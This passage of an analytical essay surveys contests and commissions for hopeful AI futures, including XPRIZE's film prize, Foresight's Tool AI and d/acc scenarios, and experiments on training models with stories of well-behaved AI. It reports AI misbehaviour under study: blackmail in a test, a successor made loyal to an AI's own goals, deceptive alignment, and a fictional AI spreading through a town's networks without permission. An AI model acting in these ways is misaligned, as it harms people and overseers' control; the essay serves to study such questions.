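FLI's contest produced detailed worlds, but 23-year timelines and answers to 14 policy prompts are unlikely to reach a mass audience. Other sponsors have paid for hopeful AI stories in forms that are easier to follow or create. The XPRIZE Foundation, a nonprofit that runs large prize competitions, paid for short films. The Foresight Institute taught beginners to build their own worlds. Astral Codex Ten's grant program paid for thousands of novels meant for training AI systems, so hardly any people will read them.

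### The Future Vision XPRIZE

Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who founded XPRIZE, opened the Future Vision competition on 9 March 2026 and closed it on 15 August. XPRIZE's announcement, *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, invited anyone in the world to submit hopeful visions of a "technology-enabled future". Entrants submitted a three-minute short film or trailer and a written treatment of up to 12 pages. They did not have to say when the story took place or how the world got there, and the announcement did not require the story to involve AI.

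Entrants could use live action, animation, AI or a mixture. Diamandis encouraged filmmakers to use AI any way they chose, except to write or generate scripts, according to Observer's *XPrize's Peter Diamandis Funds Films to Challenge Hollywood's Dystopian Narrative* (2026). He also ruled out films made "without a human in the loop", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers* (2026). An organizer can't easily tell whether AI wrote three minutes of dialogue, so the script rule relies largely on the entrants' honesty.

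The winner receives $100,000 and $2.5 million towards a feature film. Four runners-up get $100,000 each, and ten finalists were to get $10,000 each, according to the judges' announcement by XPRIZE (2026). An audience award adds $50,000. These prizes total $3.15 million, a little less than the advertised $3.5 million, and almost 80 per cent of that total goes into one film. The $2.5 million is an equity investment, as Mega reported in *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* (2026), which normally means that the investor owns a share of the film and may earn the money back. Republic Film, another partner, plans to let the public invest too.

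Google and the talent management company Range Media Partners backed the prize through 100 ZEROS, their joint film initiative. The software company Salesforce was the presenting sponsor. The other sponsors and donors included the investment firm ARK Invest, the video-game company Xsolla, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, and Rod Roddenberry, whose father created *Star Trek*. Observer also lists Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

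In August XPRIZE named four judges: the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the novelist Neal Stephenson, Roddenberry, and Mira Lane, a vice president at Google. John Zissimos, an executive at Salesforce, had joined them by the final. Three of the five judges had ties to a backer.

In the earlier rounds, a partner organization managed the review of entries, and people complained about the judging and the content of some videos. XPRIZE responded by taking videos it considered inconsistent with its values off its YouTube playlist. It acknowledged that it had not been directly involved in the judging until then and promised to take an active part in the final phases. Its statement does not describe the complaints, so outsiders can't tell whether they were justified.

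The organizers received more than 2,500 entries, fewer than the 5,000 or even 10,000 applicants Diamandis had expected but about 17 times FLI's 144. The announced prizes come to about $1,260 per entry, compared with about $700 for FLI if it paid out its full $100,000. FLI's entries were much more detailed, though XPRIZE will also get a feature film and might recover some of its money.

The organizers put 50 selected trailers to a public vote. The viewers' guide *Future Vision XPRIZE* recommends several, including *Rock Rider*, in which a space trucker hauling a town-sized asteroid to Earth finds a stowaway with proof that humanity was never alone. The guide's description does not mention AI. A sponsor who wants stories about AI has to ask for them, as FLI did.

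### *The Gifted*

The winner, announced in Los Angeles on 25 September, was *The Gifted*, by an independent filmmaker who calls himself Jeff Synthesized. It also won the audience vote. The runners-up were *Nobody Dies on Mars*, *Thorne Protocol*, *Senti* and *Slingshot*.

In *The Gifted*, an 11-year-old boy tries to rebuild his dead mother from her texts, her voice and her diary. An AI awakens and quietly cares for everyone in town through the town's networks, according to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), a summary of Google's announcement. An Albanian news report, *Filmi i shkurtër i prodhuar me AI «The Gifted» fiton garën inauguruese*, adds that the AI never gives orders and only asks questions. It also says that Jeff Synthesized did the directing, editing, music and voice mixing alone, between long hours at work.

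Unlike most of the scenarios in earlier sections, this story takes place in one town, no company or government builds the AI, and there is no race with China. Synthesized evidently presents empathy as the best thing technology can offer, which is a more specific idea of a good future than growth or longer lives.

As an account of how AI could go well, though, the plot has an obvious problem. A child builds a powerful system that nobody has tested, and it gets into the town's networks. Before the final act, much the same events could appear in a horror film. The published summaries give no reason for the system's good behaviour except that it was made with love. The Kenyan team in FLI's contest relied on something similar by having people raise AGIs in nurseries, and Kokotajlo would probably count both as convenient luck.

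The feature film may deal with this, since it will need more conflict than a trailer. But a three-minute film favors a memorable character or image and has little room to explain why a future turned out well. The 12-page treatments can include some of those reasons, but most viewers will see only the trailers. XPRIZE could keep more of the substance by publishing the finalists' treatments beside their films.

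### The sponsors' interests

Diamandis argues that films such as *Terminator* and *Ex Machina* have given people a picture of a future nobody would want to live in. He told Observer that fear of AI is growing and will lead to serious social unrest. He also thinks hopeful fiction leads to useful inventions, and XPRIZE cites the communicators and video calls in *Star Trek* as examples.

*Tech-Bros wünschen sich positives Geschichtenerzählen*, a commentary on the prize in the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, points out that the people paying for optimistic stories about technology are among those who sell it or invest in it. Google once promised to make the world's knowledge accessible and Meta promised to connect humanity, but in the newspaper's view such promises faded when there were billions to be made. Europeans have since had to live with the division, falsehood and hatred that social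 networks spread. The commentary concludes that the freedom these investors demand for technology mostly makes them richer.

Diamandis's statements support part of this objection. He wants to change how the public feels about AI, and several of his backers would profit if he succeeded. He treats fear as a problem whether or not it is justified. If some of it is justified, a campaign against it could weaken public support for safeguards that people need.

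His evidence is also selective. When he challenged Fortune's reporter to name one positive film about technology, the reporter could fairly have answered *The Martian*, in which engineering saves a stranded astronaut. The *Star Trek* examples leave out the imagined gadgets that nobody built. Engineers also take ideas from dark stories. Facebook renamed itself after the metaverse, a word XPRIZE praises Stephenson for coining. The word comes from *Snow Crash*, a novel about an America that has largely collapsed into private enclaves.

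However, a sponsor's motive does not make a story false. Film studios also have a financial motive to make disaster films, and hardly anyone calls *Terminator* propaganda for that reason. *The Gifted* does not seem to flatter any company. Nobody in the published plot buys a product, and the mother's digital traces could make viewers uneasy about how much of themselves they leave online.

The prize's clearest commercial benefit to Google is that the winning film is good advertising for AI filmmaking, whatever future it depicts. In its call for entries, Google recommended its own AI video tool, Flow, though it also welcomed traditional films. One man made the winning film with AI. A Google executive was among the judges, and Google is helping to turn the film into a feature. This does not show that the judges were biased, and the separate audience vote suggests that viewers liked the film for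 its own sake.

A sponsor can answer most of the objection by giving up some control. It could leave its employees off the jury, publish the judges' scores, and state in the rules that entries may criticize the sponsors' products. It could also welcome futures in which people are better off because they restricted AI. The XPRIZE brief did not forbid such a story, since a future can depend on other technologies, but it is hard to know whether one could have won with this jury.

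### Project Hieroglyph and BlueSky

Stephenson had tried to produce useful optimism himself. In his 2011 essay *Innovation Starvation*, he complained that society no longer managed to build big things and suggested that science fiction could help by giving engineers a shared picture of something worth building. This idea led to Project Hieroglyph, based at Arizona State University's new Center for Science and the Imagination. The project encouraged writers to discuss their stories with scientists and engineers, and Stephenson asked the writers to avoid hackers, hyperspace and holocausts.

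The main result was *Hieroglyph*, an anthology published in 2014. Stephenson contributed a story about a steel tower 20 kilometres high, which nobody has built, after discussing the design with a structural engineer. Cory Doctorow's story, about enthusiasts who send a 3D-printing robot to the Moon, won a major award for short science fiction. The project's most durable product seems to have been the university centre, which has continued to bring writers and researchers together on other subjects.

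The Hieroglyph anthology is a better model than the film prize for a sponsor who cares about how a future might work. A writer who has to explain a tower to an engineer quickly learns which parts are impossible. Pairing writers with alignment researchers would suit AI stories in the same way, though alignment researchers disagree with one another much more than structural engineers do. The drawback is that few people read anthologies.

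FLI tried to reach a bigger audience through television with its BlueSky competition of October 2022, which asked for pilot scripts for half-hour or hour-long shows set in a positive future. A film or television writing credit was one way to qualify. Writers had to summarize three episodes and explain how their show depicted AI, achievements in racial or social justice and, if it came up, action on climate change. Because a series needs a steady supply of conflict, the format tests whether a good future can hold an audience's interest for longer than three minutes.

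The competition produced scripts, but none seems to have become a series. A sponsor who pays only for a script still depends on a studio to pay for the show. XPRIZE avoided this problem by setting aside most of its money for production. Still, $2.5 million is a small budget for a science-fiction feature, and a finished film has to find an audience.

### Foresight's course and challenge

The Foresight Institute instead focused on authors. After its first worldbuilding course in 2025, its Existential Hope programme put a shorter one, the *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*, on Udemy, a website for online courses. The course is free, takes an hour and a half and requires no prior knowledge. Learners complete assignments to build a hopeful world and describe the steps that might lead there. They could then enter that world in the AI Futures Challenge 2026, which was open to anyone aged 16 or over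 until 30 June and had $10,000 in prizes, including a top prize of up to $5,000.

Combining a course with a contest addresses a weakness of FLI's contest. Jackson Wagner thought many of FLI's entrants imagined worlds where alignment was easy because they had never heard that it was hard. Ninety minutes is long enough to tell entrants that, but too short to teach them much about chip supply, treaties or machine learning, so their worlds will probably depend on what they already knew.

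A course may also make entries more alike. If hundreds of people learn from the same examples and do the same exercises, their worlds may feature the same few institutions and the same idea of progress. Foresight could test this by applying the six coding questions to worlds from people who took the course and people who did not.

Foresight doesn't seem to have widely publicized the winners or the number of entries. What people learned may matter more for a course than the number of entries, but it is also unknown. A sponsor could find out cheaply by asking learners to describe two or three possible AI futures before the first lesson and again a month after the last.

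### Novels for training AI

AI systems are another possible audience. A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing, a stage called pretraining. Developers then use further training, called post-training, to turn the model into a helpful assistant. Some people worry that if most of the pretraining text about AI describes machines that lie and seize power, a model that learns it is an AI may predict that it will behave like them.

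In 2025 Astral Codex Ten's grant program gave Aaron Silverbook $5,000 to use AI to generate about 5,000 novels in which AI behaves well. The hope was that developers would include the novels in their training data, giving future models more examples of good AI to imitate.

Silverbook took up an idea that began as a joke by Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. They had written a sceptical reply to people who feared that scenarios like *AI 2027* would help bring about misaligned AI. If that were true, they said, it would be wonderful news, because anyone could solve alignment by writing a few thousand books about well-behaved AI.

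In *AI acts like a sci-fi villain because we trained it that way*, Existential Hope has since made a similar case for the film prize, presenting the XPRIZE as a source of optimistic science fiction for training AI. The trailers would not add much, however. Even at a generous 400 spoken words each, all 2,500 would total about as much text as a dozen novels.

### What the experiments found

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four language models from scratch. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which makes them small by current standards. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text averaging roughly three-quarters of a word, and the team varied only the material about AI:

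- the ordinary model learned from normal web text;
- the filtered model learned from the same text with most discussion of AI removed;
- another model had extra documents about AIs that behave badly, which made up about 1 per cent of its training text;
- the last model had the same share of extra documents about AIs that behave well.

The team used other AI systems to write almost 15 million of these extra documents, including research papers, news articles, science-fiction passages and film plots. In each one, an AI faces a difficult choice, and the text includes the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative.

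The researchers then gave each model more than 4,000 questions drawn from writing about AI safety, each with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one, inspired by a passage from *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. For 2,671 of the questions, the extra documents described similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether what the models had learned carried over to other situations.

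| Model | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

Stories of good AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions that had no matching documents. Extra stories of bad AI had a small effect that did not extend to those questions. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. The ordinary model was already close to that rate, and the extra stories of bad AI moved it almost exactly there.

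The benefit survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still made misaligned choices 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on examples of good AI. The model trained on extra bad examples did slightly better than the ordinary one after post-training, perhaps because later training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has learned to recognize. But Tice and colleagues found that some other ways of adding bad examples caused lasting harm. They also report that adding good examples lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

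These results give the novelists some encouragement, but choosing the better of two written answers is far easier than behaving well for weeks with access to a company's computers. The experiment also mixed fiction with articles and textbook chapters, so it does not show how much the fiction contributed.

In *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports more directly on fiction. It found that stories about AIs behaving admirably, along with documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, improved alignment even on tests that looked nothing like the stories. Training on situations that closely resembled a blackmail test reduced blackmail on that test but did not improve results on a separate assessment. The best methods taught Claude to explain why some actions were better than others. This is a company's account of its own product, but it fits the other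 experiment, in which the documents also gave the AI's reasons.

A commenter on Existential Hope's article doubted that such tests measure much. He argued that a model can detect when a prompt calls for the evil AI of science fiction and will produce one, just as it would produce a selfless martyr if the prompt hinted at that. He may be right about what happens inside the model, but the victim would still receive a threat if a system with access to someone's email played a blackmailer.

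### Would the novels make a difference?

At 80,000 words each, 5,000 novels would contain about 530 million tokens. Tice's team added roughly that much text in the last tenth of training, and found that adding documents only at that stage gave most of the benefit. Silverbook's novels could therefore be enough to affect a model the size of the team's if a developer added them late in training. If they were instead collected from the web as part of a dataset of, say, 15 trillion tokens, they would make up less than 0.004 per cent of it, compared with about 1 per cent in the experiment.

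Novels are also an inefficient way to teach the lesson. Every document in the experiment was about an AI making a hard choice, while a novel may contain two or three such scenes among many pages about other things. A developer who believes in the method can easily generate better-targeted text, as the researchers did, instead of waiting for outsiders to write books. Outsiders might contribute more by inventing unusual dilemmas and working out what a good AI should do in them.

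Authors who write for this purpose would need to judge good behaviour more strictly than film juries do. *The Gifted* could teach a model to ask rather than command, which seems helpful. But it might also teach that an AI with loving motives is allowed to spread through a town's networks without permission, which most alignment researchers would not want a model to learn.

The AI Futures Project's doubts hold up fairly well against this evidence, with one exception. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 becomes misaligned because of what its training rewards. If that is the main danger, better stories would not remove its cause. The experiments did not test this possibility, because their post-training was much lighter than the long training on difficult tasks that the scenario describes. A single scenario also adds very little to decades of fiction about killer robots, and even a large quantity of bad examples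 did only modest harm in the main experiment.

The exception is the joke about writing thousands of books, because that idea partly works. Adding good examples reduced misaligned choices much more than removing discussion of AI did, which should reassure people who write or sponsor dark scenarios. Developers can keep the warnings in the training data and add good examples, so authors don't have to make their futures more cheerful for the sake of AI training.

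## Commissioning scenarios and arguments for neglected views

A contest organizer can't be sure that anyone will write about the future it cares about most. A sponsor that already knows which futures are neglected can hire someone to describe them, as the Foresight Institute did with AI Pathways, its reports on Tool AI and d/acc. In 2023, Open Philanthropy instead offered prizes for essays that might change its judges' minds about AI.

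### Why Foresight chose these two futures

Tool AI is the older idea. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, argued that an AI system could work like a route planner, which finds the best road and lets the driver decide whether to take it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out d/acc in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, and returned to it in *d/acc* (2025).

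The Foresight Institute chose Tool AI because this approach might bring major benefits without the risks of building AGI. It chose d/acc because the idea was gaining support but remained abstract, partly because its advocates want many different efforts instead of one plan. An author writing a story about d/acc has to pick some of those efforts and describe them. Both reports look ahead to 2035, and the Foresight Institute offered them as starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements".

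### How the two authors worked

Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, who runs Foresight's Existential Hope programme, wrote both reports over several months. They started from two ideas that already had names and supporters, whereas the Centre for Future Generations selected its futures by morphological analysis. They then interviewed experts and took their drafts through several rounds of feedback.

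Foresight Institute's project website, *AI Pathways*, lists 13 contributors for each scenario, with no overlap. The Centre had excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation, but Foresight's contributors include people from Anthropic, Google and DeepMind. Including them is an advantage for a story about what AI companies might agree to do, although they did not speak for their employers.

Some contributors were also leading advocates of the futures they advised on. Buterin contributed to the d/acc scenario, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), who campaigns for Tool AI, contributed to the Tool AI scenario. Advocates know an idea's details well, but they have had years to get used to its weak points. Foresight does not identify any of the 26 contributors as an opponent of the pathway they discussed. A sponsor could add two or three opponents to each list at little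 cost and print their strongest objection beside the scenario.

Petrini and Erkers report that nearly all the experts they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, "at least for the near term", so the choice of experts matters. Denkenberger, commenting on the Foresight Institute's launch post, found this surprising. He had surveyed readers of two forums where people discuss AI risk, and a ban on AI agents got little support on one and one vote out of 39 on the other. He suggested that the difference might be due to his wording, which implied a permanent ban.

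Erkers agreed. Her impression was that people liked Tool AI mostly as an interim arrangement until humanity was better prepared to build AGI. She thought they might have reacted very differently to a future "locked in forever". The interviews are therefore much stronger evidence that these experts would like more time than that they want a world without AGI.

### The Tool AI future

Many of the AI systems in the Tool AI scenario are narrow. Such a tool might predict which of a million molecules will stick to a virus, and a chemist would then decide which to make. Petrini and Erkers explore whether enough of these tools could deliver most of what people hope to get from AGI.

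In the scenario, national and regional funds own part of the data centres, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. Denkenberger liked this because people who lose their wages could keep some income and influence by owning capital.

Suppose a country of 10 million people wants to pay everyone $1,000 a year from a fund that can safely pay out 4 per cent of its value annually. The fund needs $250 billion, or $25,000 per person, before it can make the first full payment. A government could borrow, tax companies or require them to hand over shares, but each method would have opponents. The dividend would be far too small to replace a wage.

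Petrini and Erkers expect poverty to remain a problem. Denkenberger is more hopeful, arguing that if AI automates office work first, demand for physical work should rise and lift most people out of poverty, at least until robots do that work too. This would require that former accountants, for example, be able and willing to become electricians, and that the added electricians not drive down pay.

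### Why would developers stop at tools?

The weakest premise of the Tool AI scenario is that companies would hold back from building more autonomous systems while their competitors went ahead. The writer Gwern Branwen challenged this premise in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that systems which act for themselves will be worth more to customers and will also learn better, because they can choose what to try next.

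Human approval slows AI systems down, which creates commercial pressure to remove it. If a job takes 1,000 steps and a person needs one minute to approve each, the approvals alone take almost 17 hours. A system that needs one second a step and no approval finishes in about 17 minutes. The software measurements that Britain's Government Office for Science cited suggest that developers can already sell something close to this, and few customers who bought such a system would want to approve every step.

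A programmer can also turn a tool, such as a model that only gives advice, into a simple agent by writing a short program that carries out the model's advice and prompts it for the next step. A law that banned agents but allowed capable advisory models would therefore need to cover customers as well as developers.

One answer from the scenario's supporters, given by Erkers, is that the limits could be temporary, which should make them easier to accept. But the agreement needs to state a condition for ending them, or companies will argue every year that it is time to lift them. Chips and research will also keep improving in the meantime, so the first company to break the agreement could advance faster than it would have before the limits began.

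Aguirre offers an argument from self-interest. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that people will not be able to control true superintelligence, any more than a fern could control General Motors. If he is right, the company that first builds superintelligence will not control it, and neither will its government. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to stop, but the argument does little to restrain a developer who thinks that control is possible, or that several more profitable products can be released before the dangerous stage.

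Aguirre therefore wants rules as well. In *Tools or Agents?*, an Existential Hope episode that accompanied the scenarios, he discussed how incentives, legal liability and design choices could steer companies toward tools. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026), he added limits on access, guardrails outside the AI system and international cooperation to that list.

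Liability shows the promise and limits of this approach. In a hypothetical case, an autonomous system would earn its developer $10 billion a year more than a tool would, but has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion a year, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would choose the tool. But a company worth $200 billion can't lose more than $200 billion. Its expected loss is $4 billion a year, so the autonomous system still looks like the better investment.

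Compulsory insurance would narrow that gap if insurers were willing to cover such a loss. It would not help with a disaster that left nobody to sue, and a rival in another country might face neither the lawsuits nor the premiums. The Tool AI future therefore depends on an international agreement at least as much as on technology or company policy. Plan A also depends on such an agreement, and gives far more attention to how governments would verify it.

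### The d/acc future

In the d/acc scenario, progress comes from local groups that coordinate with one another, using systems that protect privacy and can survive shocks. Much of the detail concerns ordinary infrastructure, such as small local power grids that run on solar panels and batteries. These buy electricity from the national grid when it is cheap, sell it back when it is expensive, and disconnect within moments if the national grid fails. Local farms in shipping containers and seed cooperatives supplement large-scale agriculture, so that people have some food in a crisis. Scientists combine university work with open-source projects, commercial work and prediction markets, which makes them less dependent on any one institution.

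Petrini and Erkers also explain how these projects spread. Equipment became cheaper, and communities made money from it by trading power and helping to stabilize the grid. The most successful projects stayed connected to the grid, sold it services, and used the income to pay for their own backup. This explains better than most of the 2022 contest winners did why people would adopt a reform, because it doesn't require anyone to act out of public spirit.

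Denkenberger, who has researched very small nuclear reactors, reviewed the engineering. He agreed about selling services to the grid and liked using electric vehicles for backup power. But he thought batteries were far too expensive for storing several days' electricity, and he called farming under artificial light inefficient and costly. He thought tiny reactors might suit remote parts of Alaska, which now ship in diesel, but would struggle to compete elsewhere. He also expected most scientists to prefer specializing.

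The scenario has a conflict between earning money from batteries and keeping them ready for blackouts. A battery that trades power might charge and discharge 300 times a year. If it earned 10 cents per kilowatt-hour each time, every kilowatt-hour of capacity would bring in $30 a year. Capacity that a town keeps full for a rare three-day blackout earns almost nothing. A town that buys batteries for profit will therefore buy only enough storage for an evening, and some of that may be empty when the blackout starts. Storage that could last through the whole blackout would need other funding.

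Petrini and Erkers admit that rich communities can afford backup for several days while poor ones remain exposed, and that this gap becomes a new form of inequality.

### Would defence keep pace with attack?

The d/acc scenario depends on defence keeping up with attack as AI strengthens both. The case that it can is fairly good for infrastructure, because the same preparations help a town survive a power cut whether a storm, a hacker or an army causes it.

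Decentralization can make small failures more common but enormous ones rarer. Suppose one grid serves 100 towns and has a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that blacks out all of them. If the towns had separate grids with less expert protection, each might face a 3 per cent chance. The average number of towns that lose power each year would rise from one to three, but the chance of all 100 losing power at once would almost disappear.

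This works only if the grids fail independently. In the scenario, AI software moves power between the national grid, local batteries and cars. If most towns bought that software from the same supplier, one flaw could shut down all their grids. A d/acc programme would therefore need to pay for several competing systems, even though a single one would be cheaper.

If infections with a new disease double every four days, one case becomes about 33 million in 100 days. If a vaccine arrived after 60 days instead of 100, there would be only about 33,000 cases by then. But if cleaner indoor air slowed the doubling time to eight days, there would be fewer than 6,000 cases after 100 days. These figures ignore immunity and changes in behaviour, but they suggest that defences already in place can matter more than a very fast response. People have to install these defences before they know which attack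 is coming, when voters are least willing to pay for them.

In *d/acc*, Buterin accepts that if superintelligence is only a few years away, speeding up defensive technologies may not be enough, and people may also have to slow down dangerous ones. He prefers to begin with liability. If that proved too weak, he would support a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two to gain time. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their continued use every week.

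Buterin's switch could turn off most of the world's AI hardware, and such a highly centralized safeguard gives up some of what makes d/acc attractive. He would reduce the danger by requiring all the bodies to agree and by making it impossible to exempt a favoured country or company. But his plan still needs chipmakers and great powers to cooperate, as Tool AI does.

Erkers discussed combining the two pathways in Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). Better defences would support limits on autonomy by limiting the damage if a few developers ignored the rules and built agents. But the pathways also conflict, because d/acc aims to spread power widely. Limits on autonomy are easiest to enforce when a few companies control the strongest models, since anyone who can run a model at home can also turn it into an agent.

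### What they add to the range

The table codes the two scenarios on the six questions. A dash means Foresight's descriptions leave the answer open, and some of the other entries are judgements.

| Scenario | Capability | Speed | Control | Safety | Setting | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Needs supervision | Steady | Companies, under public oversight | Limits on autonomy work | – | Well, though poverty remains |
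| d/acc | – | – | Anyone | Defences work | – | Well, though some places stay exposed |

The most valuable addition is the pair of answers in the d/acc row, that many people hold powerful technology and that the safeguards work. The Centre for Future Generations removed worlds in which powerful open models cause little misuse, and both British sets paired wide access with weak safety, so a reader of the official sets would hardly know that anyone thought this combination possible. The scenario does more to describe such a world as it might look than to prove that the safeguards would hold.

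The Tool AI row looks less original than it is because the Centre's Plateau and Big AI also feature useful systems that need supervision. In Plateau, AI stays limited because the technology disappoints, whereas in Foresight's story people could go further and decide not to. The six questions don't record this difference, which matters to politicians because, of these two futures, only Foresight's requires them to act.

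A writer can also cover neglected ground without a commission. *AI in 2035*, by Thilo Stadelmann, an AI professor in Switzerland, changes a few assumptions and traces their effects on society over 10 to 15 years, aiming to stay realistic while adding "a pinch of hope". He begins with the AI industry of 2025, in which a few start-ups spend huge amounts of venture capital on the promise of AGI within two years. He expects the chips they buy to be worthless after about five years, so a collapse in funding would leave investors with little to resell.

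Stadelmann calls his three assumptions mild. One is that there will be no fundamental leap towards AGI, and the story opens with a plateau from 2025 to 2028. This assumption looks bolder in light of the software measurements that British officials cited a year later, though it may have sounded cautious in 2025. His hopeful society also has time to adapt because the technology disappoints, so it is closer to the Centre's Plateau than to Tool AI. Stadelmann hoped that many more scenarios would follow. One author with a website can publish a scenario this way for almost nothing, and Foresight's money mainly paid for interviews, criticism and an audience.

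### Turning the story into forecasts

Foresight worked with the forecasting website Metaculus to write questions about key milestones in both scenarios. Anyone can submit a forecast, and the questions remain open until 2030. Prizes totaling $5,000 went to the eight best comments. The competition ended in November 2025, too early to judge the accuracy of most forecasts, so it made sense to reward insight instead.

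A forecast on one milestone is useful because it makes precise a claim that a reader might otherwise overlook. It does not directly test the scenario, because Foresight presents each future as plausible "given specific conditions", while a forecaster must account for the chance that those conditions never arise.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that governments agree to limit autonomous AI. If they do, a Tool AI milestone has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and otherwise 5 per cent. The overall forecast should be 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 12.5 per cent. A reader may conclude from that figure that the authors misjudged the milestone, when the obstacle is that an agreement is unlikely. Asking separately how likely the agreement is, and how likely the milestone is if governments agree, would show whether the low forecast comes from the agreement or the milestone.

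The whole story would not be likely even if every milestone had a high forecast. The table gives the chance that all the milestones in a chain happen, assuming they are independent.

| Chance of each milestone | Three milestones | Five milestones | Ten milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |

A forecaster could therefore give each of ten events a 90 per cent chance and still expect a scenario that requires all ten not to happen. Stadelmann's approach of changing only a few assumptions reduces this problem, because three assumptions with an 80 per cent chance each have about an even chance of all being true.

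Real milestones are rarely independent. A Tool AI future might have five: a strict liability law, a large company that withdraws its agents, a second country that copies the law, a medicine designed by a narrow system, and the first dividend from a public fund. A government that passes the liability law is also more likely to set up the fund. If a friendly and a hostile political climate are equally likely, and each milestone has a 95 per cent chance in the friendly one and a 65 per cent chance in the hostile one, then each has an 80 per cent chance overall. The chance of reaching all five is about 77 per cent in the friendly climate and 12 per cent in the hostile one. The average is about 44 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the milestones were independent.

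Given only the five separate forecasts, the chance that all five milestones happen could be anywhere from zero, if no more than one can fail, to 80 per cent, if they all succeed or fail together. To calculate it, forecasters would have to estimate the chance of each milestone assuming the earlier ones had happened, then multiply those estimates.

Because the milestones are linked, the outcome of one changes the forecasts for those that follow. In the example, if the liability law failed, the hostile climate would become much more probable, and the forecast for each remaining milestone should fall from 80 to about 69 per cent. A sponsor who updated the story each year could tell readers which later events had become doubtful.

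A scenario can also be useful without coming true in full. If it has five independent milestones, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance that at least four happen is about 74 per cent. A funder who wants to support public dividend funds may not mind if the medicine never arrives. But without the agreement that stops companies from building agents, the future would be different from the one in the scenario, even if the other four milestones happened.

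There is also reason to be cautious about forecasters' numbers. Open Philanthropy reviewed an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found that the site's forecasts only narrowly beat chance. They also did worse than Metaculus's usual forecasts of numerical quantities, even though the tournament offered prize money. Some questions measured AI progress poorly. One tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations. Most questions came due before ChatGPT's release or shortly after it, so the result may not apply to forecasters today.

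In 2023, Metaculus and FLI held an earlier workshop, also called AI Pathways, that used scenarios and forecasts in the opposite order. Professional forecasters and subject experts assigned probabilities to a range of plausible scenarios, hoping to work out which policies would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI. Foresight began with two futures it wanted people to consider, then asked for forecasts. The workshop's order suits a government choosing between policies because it starts with the decision. Foresight's order is better for an idea that forecasters would otherwise consider too unlikely to discuss.

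### Paying people to disagree

Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest paid for arguments, instead of stories, about how soon AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe. Entrants did not have to oppose the funder's views, but the judges' published estimates gave them a rough idea of those views. Open Philanthropy wanted essays that would inform the judges' thinking, and a good argument against their position was an obvious way to do that.

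The contest received 135 submissions and awarded $225,000 in prizes, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. This was about $1,670 per submission, more than FLI or XPRIZE offered per entry, and entrants did not have to produce art, a film or a 23-year timeline.

One top prize went to *AGI and the EMH*, by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who looked for evidence in interest rates. If investors expected AI to make everyone much richer soon, they would have less reason to save, and if they expected it to kill everyone, they would have even less. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher rates. In a simple version of the economists' formula, the interest rate after inflation equals people's impatience plus expected growth. With impatience at 1 per cent, growth of 2 per cent gives a rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 10 per cent gives 11 per cent. Long-term rates were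 far below 11 per cent, so the three concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Markets may be wrong, however, so the essay is most persuasive to people who trust them.

Quintin Pope won the other top prize for *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities that leaves it no longer aligned, and people who fear one often compare it to the rapid rise of humans. Pope argued that humans leapt ahead when culture let each generation pass on what it had learned, which genes had not done. AI developers already train knowledge directly into their systems, so he saw no similar store of wasted learning that AI could suddenly begin to use.

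In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, David Wheaton argued that a model would probably understand what its developers wanted before it could scheme against them. Zach Freitas-Groff used groups of comparable cases to make starting estimates of the danger. Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people probably doesn't pose an existential risk. His essay could support Tool AI, since it suggests a way to build useful systems without the most dangerous kind of training.

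Like the Metaculus example, Alex Bates's *"Dissolving" AI Risk* is about chains of events, but these lead to catastrophe. Bates split the risk into steps that must all go wrong and gave each step a range of possible probabilities instead of a single figure. In most of the resulting combinations the risk was fairly low, but a minority with very high risk pulled up the average. If he is right, finding out which kind of world we live in is more useful than arguing about the average.

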